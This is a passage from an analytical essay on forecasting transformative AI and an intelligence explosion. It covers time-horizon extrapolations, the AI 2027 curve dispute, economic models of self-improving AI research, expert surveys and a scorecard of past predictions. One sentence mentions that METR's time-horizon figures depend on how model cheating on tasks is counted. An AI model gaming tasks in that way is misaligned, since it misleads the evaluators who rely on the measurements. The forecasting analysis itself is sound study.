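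Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, attributes the forecast's late date to its growth rate. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computing, the amount available adjusted for better algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's later figures put the growth at 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from algorithms, which Cotra had expected to become about 30 percent more efficient each year but which became three times as efficient each year. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, an easy task for which researchers had already found many of the efficiency gains, and had said openly that she had spent the least time on this part.

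The retrospective estimates that AI had to cover about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. The choice of anchors, by contrast, made little difference, because the highest and lowest cancel out. Keeping only the anchor based on a human brain that plans over hours to days barely changes the model's estimate.

So an error in the level isn't always what makes a forecast wrong. But the evidence for Cotra's anchors is that they fit how far AI still seems to have to go. Epoch could check the growth rate after five years, while nobody can check the level until transformative AI exists.

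In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms he has heard of the method and values it for setting limits on the date. Setting limits requires less precision than pinpointing a date, but the early limit also depended on the growth rate. According to the retrospective, the model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

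### When a horizon reaches a working month

Such forecasts now usually use METR's time horizon. Suppose the event to be forecast is a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. In March 2026, METR put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. From 16 hours, reaching 167 takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. The model's 80 percent horizon was about 3 hours, and reaching 167 hours from there takes about 5.8 doublings.

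METR measured a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, and later estimates cluster around four months. The slowest rate here, 207 days, is close to the seven months METR found for the period from 2019 to 2025. Counting from mid-March 2026 gives these dates:

| Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches 167 hours | 80% horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | August 2027 |
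| 4 months | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| 207 days | February 2028 | June 2029 |

The starting values are uncertain because 16 hours is the upper limit of what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Every date in the middle column moves one doubling time earlier if the true value was 32 hours, or one later if it was 8 hours. With a doubling time of four months, the date ranges from January to September 2027.

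The rule for how to count cheating matters even more. By the highest of METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, AI's time horizon had already passed one working month in June 2026. If it started from the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, and doubled every four months, it would reach a working month in about October 2027.

A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) did a similar calculation for the 80 percent horizon. Using a doubling time of 125 days and the trend up to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, the commenter projected that the horizon would reach one month in February 2029, a year later than the matching entry in the table. The two doubling times are almost the same, so the extra year must come from a different starting point or a different definition of a month.

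Changing the level shifts the forecast date more than changing the speed does. At four months per doubling, a 50 percent horizon of one 40-hour week falls in August 2026, and an 80 percent horizon of a 2,000-hour working year falls in about May 2029. Those dates are more than two and a half years apart, compared with thirteen months between the fastest and slowest rates in the middle column. No measurement shows that AI research would start to run itself at a horizon of one month, which is just a convenient length. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that it would take a horizon between a few weeks and a few months, according to the retrospective on Cotra's model.

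### Three curves through the same point

All of those dates assume exponential growth. The next table compares three curves that start at 16 hours and initially grow at nearly the same speed. The first is exponential. On the second, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The third is S-shaped and levels off at 200 hours.

| Curve | Horizon after 4 months | Reaches 167 hours | Horizon in July 2029 |
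|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 4 months | 32 hours | May 2027 | about 16,000 hours |
| Doublings that shorten by 10% | 32 hours | March 2027 | infinite |
| S-shaped, ceiling of 200 hours | 30 hours | February 2028 | 198 hours |

No test could distinguish the curves after four months, but three years later they are far apart. If the ceiling were 100 hours, the S-shaped curve would never reach a working month.

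Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, argue for S-shapes. They model the history of AI as a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of the technology:

N(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave has a ceiling aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ at which it grows fastest, and a width wᵢ. The model fits three waves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The third grows fastest around 2024 and fades between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental innovation starts another. Jin and colleagues conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

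Their data can't support that conclusion, because they count systems and papers rather than measure what the systems can do. Similarly, car makers could stop launching new models while the existing ones kept getting faster. The close fit of the logistic waves doesn't establish the shape of the growth either, because a rival formula fit almost as well. The log-periodic power law, normally used for growth that speeds up towards a critical date, explained 99.95 percent of the variance, against 99.96 percent for the logistic waves. The third wave's ceiling is also an extrapolation, since the data stop before that wave's midpoint.

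Kurzweil thought that every computing technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but that a new one has always taken over before the old one stopped improving. Jin and colleagues agree with him that past progress was a series of stacked S-curves. They disagree about whether the next one will come in time, which can't be determined by fitting a curve to the earlier ones.

At the other extreme, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, 2026) fits a hyperbola to five measures: scores on the knowledge test MMLU, the amount of AI output a dollar buys, the gaps between major model releases, the share of code written by the assistant Copilot, and the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. It calculates the date of the singularity to the millisecond, on a Tuesday in 2034.

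The exercise is partly a joke, like von Foerster's Friday, but it shows a problem with fitting such curves. For four of the five measures, the fit kept improving as Pedersen moved the date of infinity further away, because a hyperbola that reaches infinity far in the future is nearly a straight line today. Any date from those measures would only have reflected where he stopped searching. The exact day comes from the count of papers alone, so when Pedersen corrected three wrong MMLU scores that a reader had found, the date stayed the same to the millisecond.

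He concludes that machines improve at a constant rate while human excitement accelerates. His conclusion about excitement is reasonable, but the one about machines doesn't follow, because he took the logarithm of output per dollar before fitting, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. MMLU scores can't pass 100 percent, and the Copilot series has only two points.

### The dispute over AI 2027

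The choice of curve became a subject of public argument in 2025. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario, written up by Scott Alexander, in which AI becomes superintelligent. It drew on a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others of when AI would program better than the best human programmers. The forecasters gave considerable weight to time horizons growing faster than exponentially even before AI speeds up research, and one of them had put the chance at 45 percent.

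*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines the roughly 300 lines of code. Much of the critique argues that the faster-than-exponential curve is poorly justified and doesn't fit past data well. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response that defends using such models, largely agrees about the curve. Its writer had already set the probability of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious.

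A forecaster who assumes that each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last has fixed much of the answer before looking at how capable AI is. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, whatever the starting horizon. An AI that could manage only one-minute tasks would reach tasks that take a working month in about 30 months, compared with 53 if every doubling took four months.

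Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged some mistakes and unclear explanations, and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding them. They did not accept that the errors overturned their main conclusion about how soon superhuman programmers could arrive. They also defended publishing an imperfect model, because others can then see where the estimates come from and criticise or improve them. Lifland had released an updated model shortly before the critique, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

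There is a reasonable case for some acceleration. A system that matched people on tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, so if one is ever built, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The doubling time has also shortened since 2024, but a single speedup that year, when AI companies began to let models compute for longer before answering, explains the same data without any further shortening.

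*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to how closely a curve must match past data, and finds titotal's standard too strict in places. A poor match is a much stronger reason to reject a curve than a good match is to choose one, as the three curves above show. Titotal was right that the forecasters needed a better argument for a curve that affected their forecast so much, although choosing the exponential is also an assumption about the future.

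The forecasters have since revised their dates in both directions. Their milestone is now the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly earlier dates again, from a model that used time horizons to set how much effective computing an automated coder would need. This milestone is easier to recognise than a time horizon of some number of hours, but the forecaster still has to guess which horizon corresponds to it.

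## Building a forecast from a model of the feedback loop

The dispute over *AI 2027* was about which curve to draw through past measurements, but even a perfect fit wouldn't show whether progress will run away. AI companies hired more researchers and bought more chips every year while their software improved, and a curve doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

A causal model includes how much research each improvement takes, which the trend in software progress alone doesn't show. Suppose software has been improving threefold a year. The same trend could have come from research effort growing by 73 percent a year, threefold, or ninefold. If AI then takes over the research, effort can grow only as fast as the software improves. Progress will speed up if effort had been growing by 73 percent a year, continue at the old rate if it had been growing threefold, and slow down if it had been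 growing ninefold.

### The equation

The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who devised it in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Let A be the level of AI software, defined so that A doubles when a given result takes half as much computing. Let R be research effort. Then

dA/dt = θ R^λ A^(1−β)

where θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and λ is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of the software:

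growth rate = θ R^λ / A^β

While people do the research, this rate stays constant only if R^λ grows as fast as A^β. The returns to research, r = λ/β, therefore equal the growth rate of the software divided by the growth rate of the effort. If r is 0.5, effort has to quadruple each time the software doubles.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, then doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate varies as A^(λ−β). As the software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and falls if r is below 1. Population growth once worked the same way, with people in place of software. r is one way to measure the size of the returns, which Chalmers's proportionality thesis left open.

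When β = 1 and λ is 1.2, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, because 2^(−0.2) is 0.87. With the same β and a λ of 0.8, each takes 15 percent longer. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, the tenth takes three and a half months with the higher λ and three and a half years with the lower one. With the higher λ, the infinite series of doublings takes about 7.7 years in total.

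The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only 7 percent less time than the last, and the whole series takes 15 years instead of 7.7. Because researchers duplicate each other's work, the slower case is probably more realistic for that value of r.

Software cannot improve without limit, so r must eventually fall below 1 even if it is above 1 today. A forecast therefore also needs estimates of the size of the first speedup from automation and how much further software can improve. Davidson and Houlden (2025) model both in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

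### What the estimates of r rest on

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide one growth rate by the other. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) does this for the United States economy from 1948 to 2014, dividing productivity growth of 1.41 percent a year by research input growth of 5.15 percent to get an r of 0.27. The paper also describes linear regression, a Bayesian method for fields with few data, and a maximum-likelihood fit that allows for random shocks, which gave about 0.25 for the same economy. At that value, growth from an automated research loop would soon fade.

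The agreement between the two methods is less reassuring than it looks. Productivity and research input rose together so closely that 67 years of data contain only as much information about λ and β separately as about three independent years would. Erdil and colleagues couldn't even rule out that λ is zero, in which case extra research had no effect and the ratio of growth rates is meaningless. The estimate of r also depends a good deal on how research input is measured. For a chess program, one could count the people who work on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. The smaller group usually grows faster in a young field because it starts from almost nothing, so counting it gives a lower r.

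An economy's productivity is a poor stand-in for AI software. The same survey also covers chess engines and other programs, but Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe its evidence on whether returns are high enough for runaway growth as imperfect and mixed. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, are more optimistic and argue that the loop could overcome diminishing returns without additional chips. But their paper and Davidson and Houlden's both draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, and Besiroglu also co-wrote the survey, so these two papers and the survey shouldn't count as three independent findings.

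Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated r for AI itself by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort, meaning staff and computing together. They took an estimate that efficiency triples each year and assumed that effort does too, which gives an r of 1, exactly on the threshold. Among the other estimates they list, a tenfold yearly improvement in the whole software stack gives 2.1, and 1.5-fold progress at small scale gives 0.37. Effort may also be growing faster than threefold by now, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower r.

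The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). In the equation above, that means β is greater than zero. This makes an explosion less likely but still possible, because progress still speeds up if λ is larger than β.

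### Whether thinking can replace experiments

So far the model treats research effort as one quantity. But AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and better software doesn't increase the supply of chips. Whether limited computing power stops the loop depends on how easily careful thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If staff become 1 percent more expensive relative to computing, a company raises its computing per employee by σ percent.

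Suppose that thinking and computing have equal weight in research and that a company increases its AI researchers a hundredfold without adding computing for experiments. Research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2 and tenfold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, but it wouldn't fully double however many more researchers the company added.

Whitfill and Wu derived the condition for runaway growth in each case. With σ above 1, r still has to exceed 1. With σ equal to 1 and equal weights, r has to exceed 2. With σ below 1, β has to be negative, so that ideas become easier to find as the software improves. If β were negative, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

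To estimate σ, they gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared computing per employee with the relative price of computing and labor. The result was 2.58, which suggests that computing and researchers can easily substitute for each other. They then adjusted for the growth of the models, reasoning that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the leading model, and the estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers achieve nothing without experiments.

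Both results come from the same history. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if computing could replace staff. But models grew so quickly that the price of a single experiment on a model close to the largest size rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, perhaps because they had no alternative.

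We can't tell from the data which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that 90 percent of research and development computing went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. Getting the ratio wrong wouldn't by itself bias the results, but a change in the true ratio over the decade would.

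Eth and Davidson think there are possible workarounds, such as better algorithms that let experiments run on less compute. This doesn't help under Whitfill and Wu's second calculation, because the same algorithms also make the leading model more powerful for the compute it uses, so a company can still run only the same number of experiments near that level. Learning more from small experiments is a more promising workaround. If results from models a thousandth the size of the leading one carried over reliably, the same chips would allow a thousand times as many tests. An AI researcher that was better than people at predicting large-scale results from small experiments would ease the bottleneck, but we can't tell from the companies' spending up to 2024 whether AI will be better at this.

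Some evidence suggests that small experiments miss a lot. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss at length, found that algorithms had improved faster at large scale than at small scale. Automated researchers confined to today's chips might therefore find ideas that help only on larger machines. But companies were buying more chips each year, so they had good reason to look for such ideas. They might find different ones if the supply stopped growing.

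### Tasks that only people can do

The equation also assumes that AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones's objection that if AI can help with only some parts of research, adding more AI has diminishing returns.

Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and AI can do 60 hours of that work five times as fast. The project then takes 52 hours, so research goes 1.9 times as fast. If a new model doubles the AI's speed again, the project takes 46 hours, and no further increase in speed could bring it below 40. But if the new model were only as fast as the original and could do 80 hours of the work, the project would take 36 hours. Past a certain point, widening the range of tasks AI can do helps more than making it faster at the tasks it already does.

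*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this distinction into a model. Better software lets each unit of computing do more research, and it separately shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If the second effect is strong enough, it can overcome Jones's objection. For a rough idea of how strong, suppose that AI's part of the work takes no time and that the human share halves whenever the software becomes four times as good. Research effort then grows only with the square root of A, and progress speeds up only if r is above 2. The objection therefore raises the required returns, but it rules out the loop completely only if AI can never do some necessary tasks. The model leaves out shortages of computing, so it covers only part of the problem.

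AI is also likely to improve some parts of its own software more than others. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing for that process to nothing, the total only halves. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress accelerates for a while and then stalls, limited by the parts AI hasn't improved. Some processes also have little room for improvement. A routine that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency.

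### Training runs and chip factories

Training time also puts a physical limit on the loop's speed. Eth and Davidson note that training a system from scratch takes months. If every new generation needs a three-month run, no round of the loop can be shorter than three months, however fast the research goes. A company could use more efficient algorithms to shorten the run, but it couldn't then use the same efficiency gain to train a better model.

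The supply of chips is another limit. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, but that pace may not last. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A software loop could still run on existing chips if r is high enough and experiments aren't the bottleneck. Limits on computing capacity matter more for forecasts in which AI transforms the whole economy.

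Physical growth, though slow, can also support a loop, because revenue from better AI buys more chips. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, the strengths of these economic loops add to the strength of the software loop, and progress accelerates by itself once the sum exceeds 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.6 would fade out alone, but it could keep going if economic loops added another 0.5. Each round of the economic loops would still require raising money and building data centres, so the acceleration would probably happen over years.

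### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues offer the most complete attempt to put numbers on the present software loop. They measure capability by Epoch's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 stands one point above Opus 4.7. The calculation follows one improvement around the loop:

1. A doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, judging by how scores have risen with training computing.
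2. Each point makes research about 9 percent more productive. This figure comes from Anthropic's engineers, who reported a fourfold gain from using AI, spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.
3. The 4.5 points therefore increase research effort about 1.5-fold.
4. With r equal to 1, effort has to double to produce the next doubling of the software at the same pace. An increase of 1.5-fold isn't enough.

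They estimate that each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for the loop to sustain itself. Their figures put the loop's strength at 0.56, where 1 is enough, so it can't sustain itself yet. They add that it appears to be strengthening, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, reached a more sceptical conclusion in September 2026. His *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Ordinary disagreement about the inputs could produce a gap as large as the one between his estimate and that of Cunningham and colleagues. The table repeats the calculation above with other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, assuming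 in every case that research effort has been growing threefold a year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Researchers 1.4 times as productive with AI | 2 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The gains of 1.4 to 2 times come from a METR survey of technical workers. The lowest of them puts the loop close to Naam's range. The fourfold gain combined with the fastest estimate of software progress puts it past the threshold, but that combination isn't very credible. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a gain on the tasks people do overstates the gain in research as a whole, because research also needs computing. So the loop probably fell short of the threshold over this period, though we don't know by how much. The estimate is also an average over roughly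 a year and a half in which the effect was rising, so it is a poor forecast for 2027.

Naam supports his view with OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Without human help, the company's models finished 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and their success rate fell to 80 percent for tasks of roughly 15 minutes. Research that runs itself would need to chain together a great many such tasks. The records are good evidence that research doesn't yet run itself, but they are weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback loop, because a model that often needs help can still save a researcher most of a day's work.

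Naam's case is stronger on diminishing returns. METR let AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' returns diminished much less, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects the opposite outcome for AI research in general. He compares it to mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to major proofs in about three years by pursuing easy gains with great persistence. Both sides expect AI to find the easy gains quickly, but they disagree about how many there are. NanoGPT is a harsh test of that because it is one small, heavily optimised program in which people had already found most of the easy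 gains.

### What would change the forecast

METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, published in November 2026, found, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training computing as the cause, guessed that AI accounts for most of the speedup, and foresaw no significant bottlenecks in the next year. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

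Even if the speedup is exactly as large as METR estimates, we can't tell from it whether r is above 1, because automation speeds up progress immediately at any value of r. Suppose AI takes over the research, doubles the total effort at once, and λ is 1. Progress then doubles in speed whatever β is. After the software doubles once more, progress is back at its old pace if r is 0.5, but at 2.8 times that pace if r is 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, which depends on r. A second and third measurement of Anthropic's pace, reported with the growth of staff and computing, would be much more informative than the first. A pace that kept rising while those inputs grew no faster would be hard for Naam to explain, and a return towards the old pace would count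 heavily against Cotra's extrapolation.

People are poor judges of their own speed, so the productivity gain per point needs a better measurement than staff opinion. In METR's informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with an older model. If the two models were less than 4.5 points apart on Epoch's index, a true doubling of research productivity would meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition. A company could measure the gain by randomly assigning research teams to an older or a newer model and comparing their results. A gain of more than 15 percent per point would refute Naam's estimate unless r were far below 1. A gain of 2 to 4 percent, as METR's survey of technical workers implies, would support his estimate.

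To help resolve the dispute over experiments, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly different amounts of labour and computing. AI labour would make this easier, because a company can double the number of agents on a project for a week without hiring anybody. If twice as many agents with the same computing for experiments made hardly any extra progress, Eth and Davidson's software-only explosion would look unlikely at any plausible r. If they made nearly twice as much progress, computing would look like a much weaker constraint, at least at today's scale. More simply, companies could ask their research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

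Estimating r mostly requires data that companies already have. They know how much computing their models have taken to train since 2024 and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents, but outsiders have had to guess at nearly all of this.

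## Expert forecasts, and how past dates have fared

People outside the AI companies can't measure the feedback loop directly, but they can ask researchers and experienced forecasters when they expect machines to match people. Several groups have done so since 2012. Public predictions go back much further, and many of their deadlines have passed.

### What AI researchers expect

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. It asks researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences about two events. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" means that machines can do the same for every occupation. For both events, the group asks respondents to consider only what is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it.

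*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the first, from 2016. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The table shows the year by which each event had a 50 percent chance of happening, according to the combined forecast.

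| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first two surveys went to authors from two conferences, and the later ones added authors from four more publications. That probably made little difference, because in 2023 authors from the original two conferences answered much like everyone else. The questions also stayed almost identical between 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and changed little after that. The drop from 2060 to 2047 therefore looks like a real change in researchers' views, after a year that included the launch of ChatGPT.

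The gap in the last column makes little sense if taken literally. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date shouldn't be later than the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the gap to the economic deployment that full automation also requires, but the survey told respondents to ignore deployment.

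Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. One possible cause is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when four jobs, including surgeon, would be automated, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a surgeon's work may well make people answer more cautiously than thinking about tasks in the abstract. At most 774 of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 answered both questions, so most never had to reconcile the two dates.

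A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents estimated the chance of an event within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The others estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. In 2023 the first group gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving within 34 years, and the second group gave it the same chance within 17 years. AI Impacts fits a probability curve to each person's three answers and averages all the curves, so the published date of 2047 lies between the two groups' estimates.

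The forecast date can't be precise if reversing the question moves it by 17 years. The trend between surveys is more trustworthy, because each survey used both versions of the question. Even the later of the two answers in 2023 was fewer years away than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

Low response rates matter only if the people who answered expected something different from those who didn't. The invitation described the topic vaguely, as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that researchers with first degrees from Asia were 84 percent as likely as average to answer and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so a fuller response would probably have produced a slightly earlier date.

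Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at those companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, but their jobs and shares depend on rapid progress, so it is hard to say whether surveying more of them would improve the forecast.

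Only 7.6 percent of the respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so campaigners are unlikely to have dominated the survey, but most respondents made fairly quick guesses. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, calls the forecasts rough estimates.

High-level machine intelligence is also different from a singularity. In 2023 the median respondent gave about even odds to the argument that AI doing nearly all research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. But the median chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession was 10 percent two years after high-level machine intelligence, and 60 percent after thirty years. Citing 2042 as the researchers' date for superintelligence leaves out the wait they expected after high-level machine intelligence.

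### Panels, a forecasting site and a poll

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. No official body will announce that AGI has arrived, so the institute often asks panelists to predict what the panel will say in future. Their answers are easy to misread. In one case, the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. Every expert could expect that and still be certain that most panelists would choose a slower scenario. The institute first reported the figure as a plain probability, then reworded it in November 2025 after readers objected, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement.

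The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asks about AGI in a similar way. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming they did, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40 percent, half of 80 percent, and reaches 50 percent only later.

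Forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. Their median date for the first general AI system was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. By July 2026 it was October 2032. The median was sixteen years ahead in 2023 and about six years ahead in both 2025 and 2026. AI kept improving quickly between 2025 and 2026, so the later date may reflect the question's awkward conditions, such as assembling a model car, more than slower progress.

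Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the earliest dates, from an online poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. In the poll, 22.3 percent said that AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent expected it in three to five years. The median answer was three to five years. Because the sample is small, the margin of error on the 22.3 percent figure is about 8 points either way.

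| Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four set tests | October 2032 |
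| Cybernews, October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 2029 to 2031 |

Differences in wording explain a good part of the spread in dates, because matching a well-trained person at many things is far easier than beating everybody at everything. But wording can't explain all of it, since the institute's definition leaves out physical work, which should make its event easier to reach than the first one in the table, yet its date is eight years later. The institute's panel contains different people, and they could take some time after the event to agree that it has happened.

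Expert opinion can also change while the forecast date stays the same. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert put even odds on high-level machine intelligence between 2040 and 2050. They defined it as doing most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Twelve years later, AI Impacts got a similar date for a much harder event.

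### What became of the old dates

In 1993 Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying the same for thirty years, so to avoid "a relative-time ambiguity" Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The fixed dates mean that his forecast fails if the event has not happened by the end of 2030, while a thirty-year forecast renewed every year would never reach its deadline.

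The table scores some well-known claims that gave a date, as of December 2026. A claim is unscorable if fair-minded people could know all the facts and still disagree about whether it came true.

| Source | Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams, 1909 | Progress becomes "a straight line to infinity" | 2025 | Wrong |
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Wrong |
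| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1967 | Wrong |
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | Critics find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music | 1967 | Unscorable |
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | Most theories in psychology take the form of programs or statements about them | 1967 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine exists, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Wrong, though hedged |
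| Moravec, 1998 | $1,000 buys 100 trillion instructions a second | 2020s | Roughly right |
| Moravec, 1998 | That speed is enough to match the brain | 2020s | Unscorable |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence exists | 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Computers match human intelligence | 2029 | Open |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI is more intelligent than any single person | 2025 | Wrong |
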